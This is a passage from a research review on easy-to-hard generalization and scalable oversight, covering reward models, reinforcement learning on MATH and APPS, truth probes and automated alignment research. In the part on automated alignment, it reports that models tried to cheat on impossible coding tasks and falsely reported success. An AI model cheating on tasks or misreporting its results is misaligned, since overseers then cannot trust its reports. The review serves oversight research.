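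The reward models didn't need to be very accurate to help. The combined 7-billion-parameter model correctly classified 74% of solutions in a balanced set of right and wrong ones, where guessing would give 50%. Such a model would often be wrong about a single solution, but many of its errors cancel out when it scores hundreds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model could even improve the choices of the 34-billion-parameter model. This is encouraging for oversight, where the model evaluating a system may be less capable than the system itself.

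Sun and colleagues take the larger advantage on hard problems as evidence that judging solutions generalizes better than writing them. But the advantage is larger partly because majority voting already gets most easy problems right, which leaves little to correct. They re-ranked solutions only with reward models trained on easy problems, so their results show that such a model helps, but not how close it comes to one trained on hard problems. The benefit also varied by subject, and was among the largest in algebra and precalculus and smallest in counting and probability.

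A reward model also can't choose a correct solution if the models don't produce one, and they failed many level 5 problems on every attempt.

### Training against the reward model

Sun and colleagues next used the reward models for reinforcement learning, so that a model could improve on hard questions without anyone supplying the answers. They tried two main algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). PPO scores new solutions as the model writes them and makes the better ones more likely. DPO trains on pairs of solutions, making the model more likely to write the higher-scoring one.

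All of the reinforcement learning runs in this table began with the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on easy MetaMath solutions:

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on levels 1–5 | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Fine-tuning on levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO, easy questions with answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| PPO, all questions with answers | 50.8% | 13.4% | 31.2% |
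| PPO, all questions with reward model, answers for easy ones only | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO, easy questions with reward model and answers | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO, all questions with reward model, answers for easy ones only | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that a model supervised only on easy problems scored 34.0%. This beat fine-tuning on all five difficulty levels (31.4%) and an earlier reinforcement learning result that also used all levels (33.0%).

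That score is weak evidence about performance on hard problems, though. Compared with fine-tuning on levels 1 to 3, the best runs solved 23 more of the 238 easy test problems but only three more of the 262 hard ones. The increase on the hard problems (levels 4 and 5), from 14.9% to 16.0%, is small enough to be chance. The overall gain may also be exaggerated, because Sun and colleagues elsewhere report a score of 30.0% instead of 28.8% for the model fine-tuned on easy MetaMath solutions.

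The hard questions weren't necessary for the best score either, since DPO reached 34.0% using only easy ones. When Sun and colleagues added the hard questions, with only the reward model scoring those solutions, DPO's score on levels 4 and 5 fell from 16.0% to 10.7%. PPO did better with the hard questions, but by only two problems on the hard levels.

Supplying the correct answers to the hard questions didn't help. A model trained with PPO on all questions with their answers solved 13.4% of the hard test problems, compared with 15.3% when trained on easy questions alone. With PRM800K, the corresponding scores were 10.7% and 14.1%. The model probably solved too few of the hard problems to learn much from them. Because the hard labels didn't improve the results, the experiment is a weak test of whether a reward model can replace them. A stronger model that learns from the answers to hard problems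 would give a clearer result.

The gain with PRM800K was somewhat larger. PPO with the reward model raised the hard score from 12.2% to 14.9%, a gain of seven problems, and the easy score from 28.2% to 45.4%. Sun and colleagues note that this training greatly changed how the model wrote its solutions, which may explain why it worked so well. In their example, the model has to find the surface area, in square inches, of a one-cubic-foot cube. Before PPO it explained its reasoning in full sentences, and afterwards it used short, separate steps. It answered 6 both times, but the correct answer is 864.

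Sun and colleagues also used hard labels to decide when to stop each reinforcement learning run by checking the model on 500 separate problems from all five levels. A developer without answers to the hard problems would have to choose the stopping point using easy ones, and might miss the moment when performance on the hard problems began to fall.

### Programming problems

Reward models trained on easy problems also helped with programming. Sun and colleagues used APPS, a benchmark that sorts programming problems into introductory, interview and competition levels. They fine-tuned Code Llama on the introductory problems and trained an outcome reward model on the same level. The model then wrote 16 programs for each test problem, and the reward model chose one. These are the shares of problems that the 34-billion-parameter version solved:

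| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all levels, one program | 22% | 5.0% | 2% |
| Trained on introductory problems, one program | 21% | 6.0% | 1% |
| Same model, reward model's choice of 16 | 30% | 10.7% | 3% |
| Same model, any of 16 correct | 44% | 18.3% | 8% |

The interview level gives the best evidence because it has 300 test problems, while the other levels have only 100 each. Using the reward model to choose among 16 programs raised the number of interview problems solved from 18 to 32. At least one of the 16 programs worked for 55 problems, so the reward model picked a working program for 58% of the problems that had one. At competition level, the gain was only two problems.

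This is a better result on hard problems than reinforcement learning gave in mathematics. But the gain comes from choosing better among programs the model could already write, so it doesn't show that the model can learn to solve new problems this way.

### When another feature is more prominent than the truth

Labels on easy examples can fit more than one rule. People nearly always label easy statements correctly as true or false, so "true" and "what a person would call true" fit the same labels. The two rules give different labels only on hard statements, where people make mistakes. Burns and colleagues discuss a related concern from theoretical work, that a model might learn to predict what a person would say instead of giving its own best answer, and correct labels on easy examples can't rule this out.

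Canavan and colleagues tested cases where truth competes with another feature. Besides using the political statements that misled their probe trained on number comparisons, they gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one correct and one wrong, to see whether various methods could identify the correct one. In one version, they added a remark that a professor had given a certain answer. The professor agreed with a randomly chosen solution, so a method that always followed the professor would be right half the time.

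Every method became less accurate, including the probe trained on number comparisons, and most lost more than ten percentage points. But most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy when the researchers added extra punctuation to one solution, and within two points when they changed the tense of one solution. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the drop in accuracy depends on how prominent a feature is in the model's internal state, and that an expert's opinion is much more prominent than punctuation or tense.

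They found the same problem with comments from news sites. When they asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched whether it was toxic about as well as whether it was explicit, or better. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, had already found that methods that use no labels tend to pick up the most prominent feature instead of the model's knowledge. Easy labels might have solved this by showing the method which feature matters, but labels on number comparisons can't teach it to ignore a professor, because no professor appears in them.

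### Questions without an answer

Supervision on easy questions may also fail to teach a model when to be unsure. Canavan and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B by mixing GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as views on gun rights. A good method should give correct solutions high truth scores, wrong solutions low ones, and opinions scores in between.

Their measure, relative confidence, is the share of the total spread in scores that comes from the mathematics:

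relative confidence = ½ × variance of mathematics scores / variance of all scores, with each set given equal weight

Suppose both sets of scores have the same average, but the mathematics scores have a standard deviation of 4 and the opinion scores a standard deviation of 1. The variances are 16 and 1, so the relative confidence is 8 / 8.5, or 94%. If the two standard deviations were equal, the relative confidence would be 50%.

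All of the methods that used easy labels or no labels had a relative confidence below 60%. If the opinion and mathematics scores had equal averages, the spread of the opinion scores would be at least 82% as wide as that of the mathematics scores. Some of these methods were still good at mathematics, ranking a correct solution above a wrong one more than 80% of the time. So good performance on answerable questions did not guarantee that a method would recognize unanswerable ones.

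A low score on this measure doesn't always mean overconfidence, because it also falls when a method gives one kind of question higher scores than the other. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that some methods without labels learned to separate mathematics from politics, while others treated opinions as ordinary facts. One method, which repeatedly put the model's own labels back into the prompt, ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

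A probe trained on the mixed data itself did well when the researchers labelled each opinion as halfway between true and false. The model's internal state therefore contained enough information to tell opinions from facts, but the easy training hadn't brought it out. The number comparisons in the easy training set all had answers. A developer could add easy questions that people can recognize as having no answer, such as whether blue is a better colour than green.

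This is a narrow test of easy-to-hard training. The easy examples all came from one set of number comparisons, and the probe had to judge each statement without any written reasoning. Adding other sets of simple statements made little difference in early trials. Canavan and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model on easy examples, however. A developer supervising hard mathematics would more likely train on easy mathematics than on number comparisons, and could include easy problems where a professor is plainly wrong.

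Canavan and colleagues also tried combining easy labels with methods that find patterns in unlabelled hard examples. This sometimes helped, but no combination worked reliably on all their tests.

### Hard problems with answers and work without them

In each of these experiments, the hard problems could be graded. MATH has an answer key, APPS has automatic tests, and Lichess has the best moves for its puzzles. The researchers hid the hard labels during training, then used them for testing. The SGR also requires these labels, because all three of its scores come from grading answers to hard problems.

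In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider work that nobody can mark in this way. Their subject is the plan to have AI agents take over AI safety research. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear standards of success, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree, such as deciding what a paper's results imply.

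Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people can reliably tell when one does. Bowkis and colleagues focus on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is consistently wrong in some way. One example is deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new AI system is safe to release. Researchers can't release a possibly dangerous system to see whether they were right, so they have to judge how much the indirect evidence proves.

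This also makes the success of current models at tasks such as writing weaker evidence that training on problems with checkable answers carries over to tasks without them. People can judge writing fairly well, and Bowkis and colleagues think that direct training on human feedback, or on models' criticism of their own work, explains the success better.

They describe easy-to-hard training for such work as choosing a "training proxy", an easier task that a developer hopes will prepare a model for the real one. Suppose the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether an AI system is honest. A developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those results are known. If the existing tests miss some forms of dishonesty, the model can become very good at predicting their results without learning to design a better test. The developer would have no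 score on the real task with which to detect this.

Mistakes in such work may also become harder to find as training continues. If people reward research that looks correct, training removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss. Current models already behave worse when a task is impossible. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People caught these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible.

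Some methods that worked on hard mathematics also depend on definite answers. Weighted voting adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer, but two research reports rarely reach the same conclusion in the same terms. A reward model could still pick the report it scores highest. In Sun and colleagues' mathematics experiments, however, picking the highest-scoring solution worked less well than weighted voting, possibly because it favours solutions that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

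Benchmarks may also make the transfer look easier because the models saw human-level work on similar problems during pretraining, a concern Burns and colleagues raise about their own experiments. Under the elicitation explanation, easy examples might bring out that knowledge. Pretraining offers no such examples of work beyond what any person has done, so the relevant knowledge may be harder to elicit.

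Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of stand-in that come closer to the real problem. The first is work that only specialists can judge, where non-specialists would supervise the model and specialists would mark the results. The second is research completed after the model's training data was collected, so researchers know the outcome but it isn't in that data. Both would test judgement on open-ended work instead of the ability to reach a number. They still need someone who knows the right answer, so they can't include the mistakes that every specialist makes.

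## Why do the studies disagree?

The studies disagree mainly because they trained models of different ability, used different training methods, and compared scores with different baselines. They also measured difficulty differently, which probably matters too but can't explain all of the disagreement. The table compares the six main studies.

| Study | Hard for whom | Difficulty groups | Training method | Task | Test set | Compared with |
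|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | People; small models for one measure | 2, usually with a middle left out | Prompts, linear probes, QLoRA | Science, trivia, word problems | Mainly hard questions | No training, and training on hard questions |
| Sun and colleagues | People | 2 | Prompts, fine-tuning, reward models, reinforcement learning | Contest mathematics, programming | All levels, some results for hard ones alone | Mainly training on all levels |
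| Yang and colleagues | People | 2 | Prompts, fine-tuning | Word problems | Pairs of an easy problem and a harder version | Other mixes of easy and hard |
| Ding and colleagues | Students, chess players, or models | 7 | Fine-tuning | Word problems, contest mathematics, chess | The whole range | Training on a random mix |
| Pikus and colleagues | The model in training | 3, plus a random tenth | GRPO | Word problems, tracking swapped objects | All difficulties | The score before training |
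| Kordi and colleagues | Thousands of other models | 10 | Fine-tuning | Six benchmarks | The other nine groups | The zero-shot baseline |

The choice of benchmark can't be the only cause, because results differed even among the five of six studies that used problems from GSM8K. Easy examples did as well as hard ones across the benchmark in Hase and colleagues' prompts, but far worse than hard ones with three of Pikus and colleagues' four models.

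### Difficulty labels and broad groups

Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies may have overestimated transfer, partly because human measures of difficulty are a poor guide to which questions are hard for models. If some "easy" questions are hard for a model and some "hard" ones are easy, the two training sets overlap in difficulty.

Two of their MMLU-Pro questions illustrate the problem. A high-school question asks how many people a pollster must survey for a 95% confidence interval with a margin of error of at most 2.5%. The formula gives about 1,536.6, which must be rounded up to 1,537, and the options include both 1,536 and 1,537. By IRT, this question is in the hardest tenth. A college question asks what class of enzyme moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another (a transferase). By IRT, it is in the easiest tenth.

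A toy calculation shows how much poor labels could matter. Suppose questions have ten levels of true difficulty for a model, and training on one level raises the score on another by 6 points, minus 1 point for each level of distance between them. Training on level 3 then raises the score on level 5 by 4 points but lowers the score on level 10 by 1 point. Assume also that training on several levels gives the average of their separate gains.

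If a researcher splits the questions by true level, the easy half contains levels 1 to 5 and the hard half levels 6 to 10. An easy training question and a hard test question are 5 levels apart on average, so easy training gains 1 point on the hard half. Two questions from the hard half are only 1.6 levels apart on average, so hard training gains 4.4 points. The SGR is 1 / 4.4, or 23%.

Now suppose the researcher splits the questions by a human label unrelated to the true level. Each half then contains all ten levels in equal proportion, and the average distance is 3.3 for both. Training on either half gains 2.7 points, so the SGR is 100%. The easy examples look as good as the hard ones because the two sets are equally difficult for the model.

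Most real labels would fall somewhere between these cases. If the label puts some questions in the wrong half at random, the results on questions labelled hard are:

| Questions in the correct half | Gain from easy training | Gain from hard training | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 100% |
| 60% | 2.6 | 2.8 | 95% |
| 70% | 2.4 | 3.0 | 82% |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.3 | 63% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 3.8 | 43% |
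| 100% | 1.0 | 4.4 | 23% |

A difficulty label that is right 70% of the time has a correlation of 0.4 with the true easy and hard halves. Kordi and colleagues found that most correlations between human measures and IRT were weaker than 0.3. The comparison is rough, but labels that weak could plausibly produce an SGR above 80% even when transfer is poor.

Kordi and colleagues also argue that splitting questions into two or three broad groups hides how training transfers across wide gaps in difficulty. In the toy case, training on the lowest level lowers the score on the highest level by 3 points, even though training on the whole easy half raises the score on the hard half by 1 point. But broad groups alone wouldn't produce a high SGR, because an accurate split into halves gives an SGR of only 23%.

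The real data don't fit the toy case very well. Hase and colleagues also sorted questions by how hard smaller models found them, comparing the easiest 30% with the hardest 30%. In the toy case, training on the lowest three levels would lose 1 point on the highest three, while hard training would gain 5.1, so the SGR would be negative. On StrategyQA, the SGR for this measure was 70%. The unusually low baseline makes that figure less reliable, but it is still far from negative. Human labels are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

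Ding and colleagues' results also count against this explanation. They found that transfer was best between similar difficulties, whether they scored difficulty from people's results or from models' answers. However, their human scores were based on whether people succeeded, which makes them better measures of difficulty than grade level or question length.

They also asked 50 people to judge which of two questions was harder. Many had trouble ranking ARC questions but not GSM8K problems. If the difference between easy and hard is less clear on ARC, that may be one reason Hase and colleagues found almost no gap there and a larger one on GSM8K.

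Kordi and colleagues didn't train their models on human-labelled groups of the same questions, which would have tested their explanation directly. Poor labels remain a plausible partial cause of the disagreement, but the size of their effect is unknown.

### Recall, arithmetic and puzzles

Kordi and colleagues got different results on different benchmarks, even though they used the same kind of difficulty score and ten groups on each. This is good evidence that the task matters, but the answer format and group sizes also varied, so the type of task may not explain all of the difference.

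Hard examples have little advantage over easy ones when a question mainly requires recall. Ten difficult biology questions in a prompt are unlikely to contain the fact needed for the next one. A model that learned about transferases in pretraining could answer a question about them just as well after easy examples. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that easy and hard prompts gave nearly equal results on science questions.

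In multi-step arithmetic, long solutions can show the model skills that short ones can't, such as keeping track of several intermediate results. Training on hard examples worked better than training on easy ones for hard GSM8K problems, especially with QLoRA. With puzzles, transfer depends on whether the harder version needs more of the same steps. Models trained on short chains of arithmetic could often follow much longer ones, but training on easy chess puzzles didn't improve scores on the hardest ones.

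The result can also depend on which part of a task researchers measure. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) describes training a model to translate specialist terms correctly. Replacing easy training examples with the same number of hard ones raised term accuracy from 78.7% to 89.9%. A training set with a quarter hard examples produced 71% of that gain. The largest improvement, 15.7 points, was in translation into Russian, which didn't appear in the terminology training data.

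Including hard examples greatly improved terminology but only slightly improved overall translation quality. On chrF, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference text, the all-easy set scored 66.5 and every set with hard examples scored between 67.0 and 67.4.

The task also determines how difficult "hard" examples are in absolute terms. Pikus and colleagues use the hardest tenth of a grade-school benchmark as their hard mathematics problems. Yadav and colleagues put all of GSM8K in their low-difficulty category, alongside levels 1 to 3 of MATH. So good results from training on the same problems could support hard training in one study and easy training in the other.

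### What each training method can learn from an easy example

An easy example in a prompt can show a model what kind of answer to give, even if the model can already solve it, but GRPO gets no training signal from a problem that the model solves on every attempt. This difference alone could make easy data useful in Hase and colleagues' experiments and nearly useless in some of Pikus and colleagues'.

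Supervised fine-tuning falls between the two. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 90%, training still pushes up that option's score, with a strength proportional to 1 − 0.9, or 0.1. If the probability is only 20%, the strength is proportional to 0.8, so the easier question has an eighth of the effect of the harder one.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) treats reinforcement learning as an automatic filter for problems of medium difficulty. The researchers copied that filter in supervised fine-tuning by training models that process images only on medium problems. They also made a version that included easy examples, because these had helped in earlier experiments.

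Two of the main studies trained the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and their results give a rough idea of how much the training setup can matter. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned it on groups of about 132 GSM8K problems, and most groups gave no gain. When Pikus and colleagues trained it with GRPO on about 747 problems, it gained 36.5 points from the easiest tenth and 40.3 from the hardest. For most groups, the two studies' results differ by more than 35 points, far more than the 3.8-point difference between easy and hard problems.

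That larger difference can't all come from the training method. The studies also used different prompts, numbers of problems and rules for reading answers. Much of the gain from GRPO may again have come from presenting answers in the expected format.

Difficulty mattered less in on-policy distillation, where a model writes its own solutions and a teacher model guides it on each word or part of a word. The model can therefore learn even from problems it solves. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) compares training on GSM8K with training on problems rated above 8 on a nine-point difficulty scale. The final average scores differed by less than two points. Both sets generally did worse than a more varied collection. This also differs from the toy case, where a mixed set is only as good as the average of its parts.

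The form of the training data can affect generalization even when the training method stays the same. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that fine-tuned models often failed on new instructions because every training example had used the same template. When the training data included varied instructions and worked reasoning, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on their benchmarks, including on versions of the tasks that differed in difficulty. Training on single-letter answers may therefore have limited transfer in Kordi and colleagues' study, although they didn't test this.

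The choice of worked solutions even reversed one comparison between easy and hard examples. Sun and colleagues put MATH examples in prompts for two Llemma models, using either easy problems (levels 1 to 3) or only level 5 problems. These are the scores on 500 test problems from all levels:

| Llemma model | Source of solutions | Easy examples | Level 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | PRM800K | 14.0% | 12.6% |
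| 34 billion parameters | PRM800K | 18.2% | 15.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | MetaMath | 14.2% | 16.6% |
| 34 billion parameters | MetaMath | 19.8% | 21.8% |

Easy examples did better than hard ones with PRM800K's solutions but worse with MetaMath's. The gaps are only 7 to 12 problems, and Sun and colleagues note that prompting results varied a good deal between runs, so some of the difference could be chance.

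### The same scores on different yardsticks

The studies disagree partly because they measure the effect of easy training against different baselines, so the same training run can look slightly helpful, weak or harmful. In the toy case with accurate labels, easy training raises the score on the hard half by 1 point over the zero-shot baseline, and its SGR is 23%. Training on a random mix of all ten levels would raise the score by 2.7 points, so easy training gets −1.7 on Ding and colleagues' measure, which uses that mix as the baseline.

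The test set can also change the result. Hard training leads by 3.4 points on the hard half, but easy and hard training both gain 2.7 points across all ten levels. Hase and colleagues' GSM8K results show a similar tie.

Two measures of transfer can also rank real results in opposite orders. Easy prompts raised Llama-2-70b's score above its zero-shot baseline by roughly 17 points on hard GSM8K problems and about 5 points on college MMLU questions. By that measure, transfer was more than three times as large on GSM8K. But the SGR was higher on MMLU, at 97% compared with 79%, because hard prompts raised the MMLU score barely more than easy prompts did.

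Sun and colleagues decided not to use a ratio like the SGR because models trained on easy problems sometimes beat models trained on problems of every difficulty. Yang and colleagues' consistency score doesn't measure accuracy on hard problems, so their results in favour of hard data don't contradict those of Hase and colleagues.

When a model drops below its zero-shot baseline, it may have failed to learn, or it may have lost an ability it already had. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) criticizes many comparisons of training methods for measuring how well models retain old abilities instead of how well they acquire new ones. Those comparisons often start with instruction-tuned models, as Kordi and colleagues' did. Some of their negative results may therefore reflect forgetting, which an SGR isn't designed to measure.

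### Starting accuracy and the amount of training

Starting accuracy is the best-tested explanation for the disagreement in reinforcement learning. Pikus and colleagues found that easy problems worked nearly as well as hard ones for the weaker Llama model, but not for their stronger models. The comparison is imperfect because the models come from different families, but the number of mixed groups in training changed as this explanation predicts.

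In Yadav and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, many problems were too hard for the model. Their smaller models did better when trained without levels 4 and 5 of MATH, the two hardest. For their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, adding those levels raised the score on level 1 from 70.9% to 75.8% but lowered it on level 4 from 38.1% to 36.7%, although differences this small could vary between runs.

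*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* helps reconcile these findings. The researchers trained models on problems that the models had solved at least once in two, four or eight attempts. Allowing more attempts added harder problems, and performance almost always improved. Harder problems can therefore help as long as the model sometimes solves them.

A pass rate measured before training also goes out of date. Li and colleagues found that the pass rates of half their GSM8K problems had changed by at least 12.5 percentage points by the end of training. Of the problems that left their original difficulty range, more than 80% returned to it at some point. Some of this movement is probably sampling noise, but a problem labelled "hard" may be hard for only part of a training run.

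In supervised training, the main difference is that Hase and colleagues started mostly with base models, which still had to learn how to respond to the task. Suppose learning the format adds 3 points to every gain in the toy case. On the hard half, easy training now gains 4 points and hard training 7.4, so the SGR rises from 23% to 54%. Training on the lowest level and testing on the highest now leaves accuracy unchanged instead of lowering it by 3 points. An instruction-tuned model that already knew the format would appear to transfer less well, even if it learned just as much about the subject.

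That explanation fits the large gains from trivial examples, but the experiments don't establish it. Hase and colleagues also tested a chat model, and its results with third-grade examples were still within a percentage point of its results with college ones.

The number of training problems made little difference when Pikus and colleagues compared training on GSM8K problems that the models usually failed with training on the rest. The easier group was larger, with about 590 to 660 problems, but cutting it to the size of the harder group lowered scores by only one or two points, compared with a gap of 12 to 14 points between the full groups.

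The number of training examples could matter more in supervised training. Hase and colleagues used a few hundred at most, while the chess experiment that found no transfer to the hardest puzzles used tens of thousands. But those experiments also differed in task and model, so the number of examples is only a possible cause of the disagreement.

### Which conflicts remain

Differences in training method and in the models' starting accuracy can explain most of the apparent conflict between Hase et al. and Pikus et al. The disagreement between Pikus et al. and Yadav et al. is also mostly about which problems a model can sometimes solve, but it is still unclear whether small models face a further limit on what they can learn.

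The GSM8K results are harder to reconcile. Ding and colleagues found that hard problems transferred poorly, while Pikus and colleagues got their best results from hard problems. Both studies used models' answers to measure difficulty. Their different training methods are a likely reason for the disagreement, but neither study tried both methods.

Fu et al. and Hase et al. still disagree about whether hard examples make better GSM8K prompts. Both measured difficulty by counting reasoning steps and put eight examples in the prompt. They used different models and different cut-offs for "hard", but no experiment has tested these differences separately to see which matters.

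The most important unresolved conflict is between Hase and colleagues, who found that training on high-school questions prepared models for college MMLU questions almost as well as training on college questions did, and Kordi and colleagues, who found that training on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro gave little benefit in the harder half. Differences in labels, instruction tuning and answer format could each explain part of this. The two results would also be compatible if training on hard questions would have gained little on the hardest MMLU-Pro questions. Kordi and colleagues' results can't rule this out because the diagonals of their heat maps are blank.
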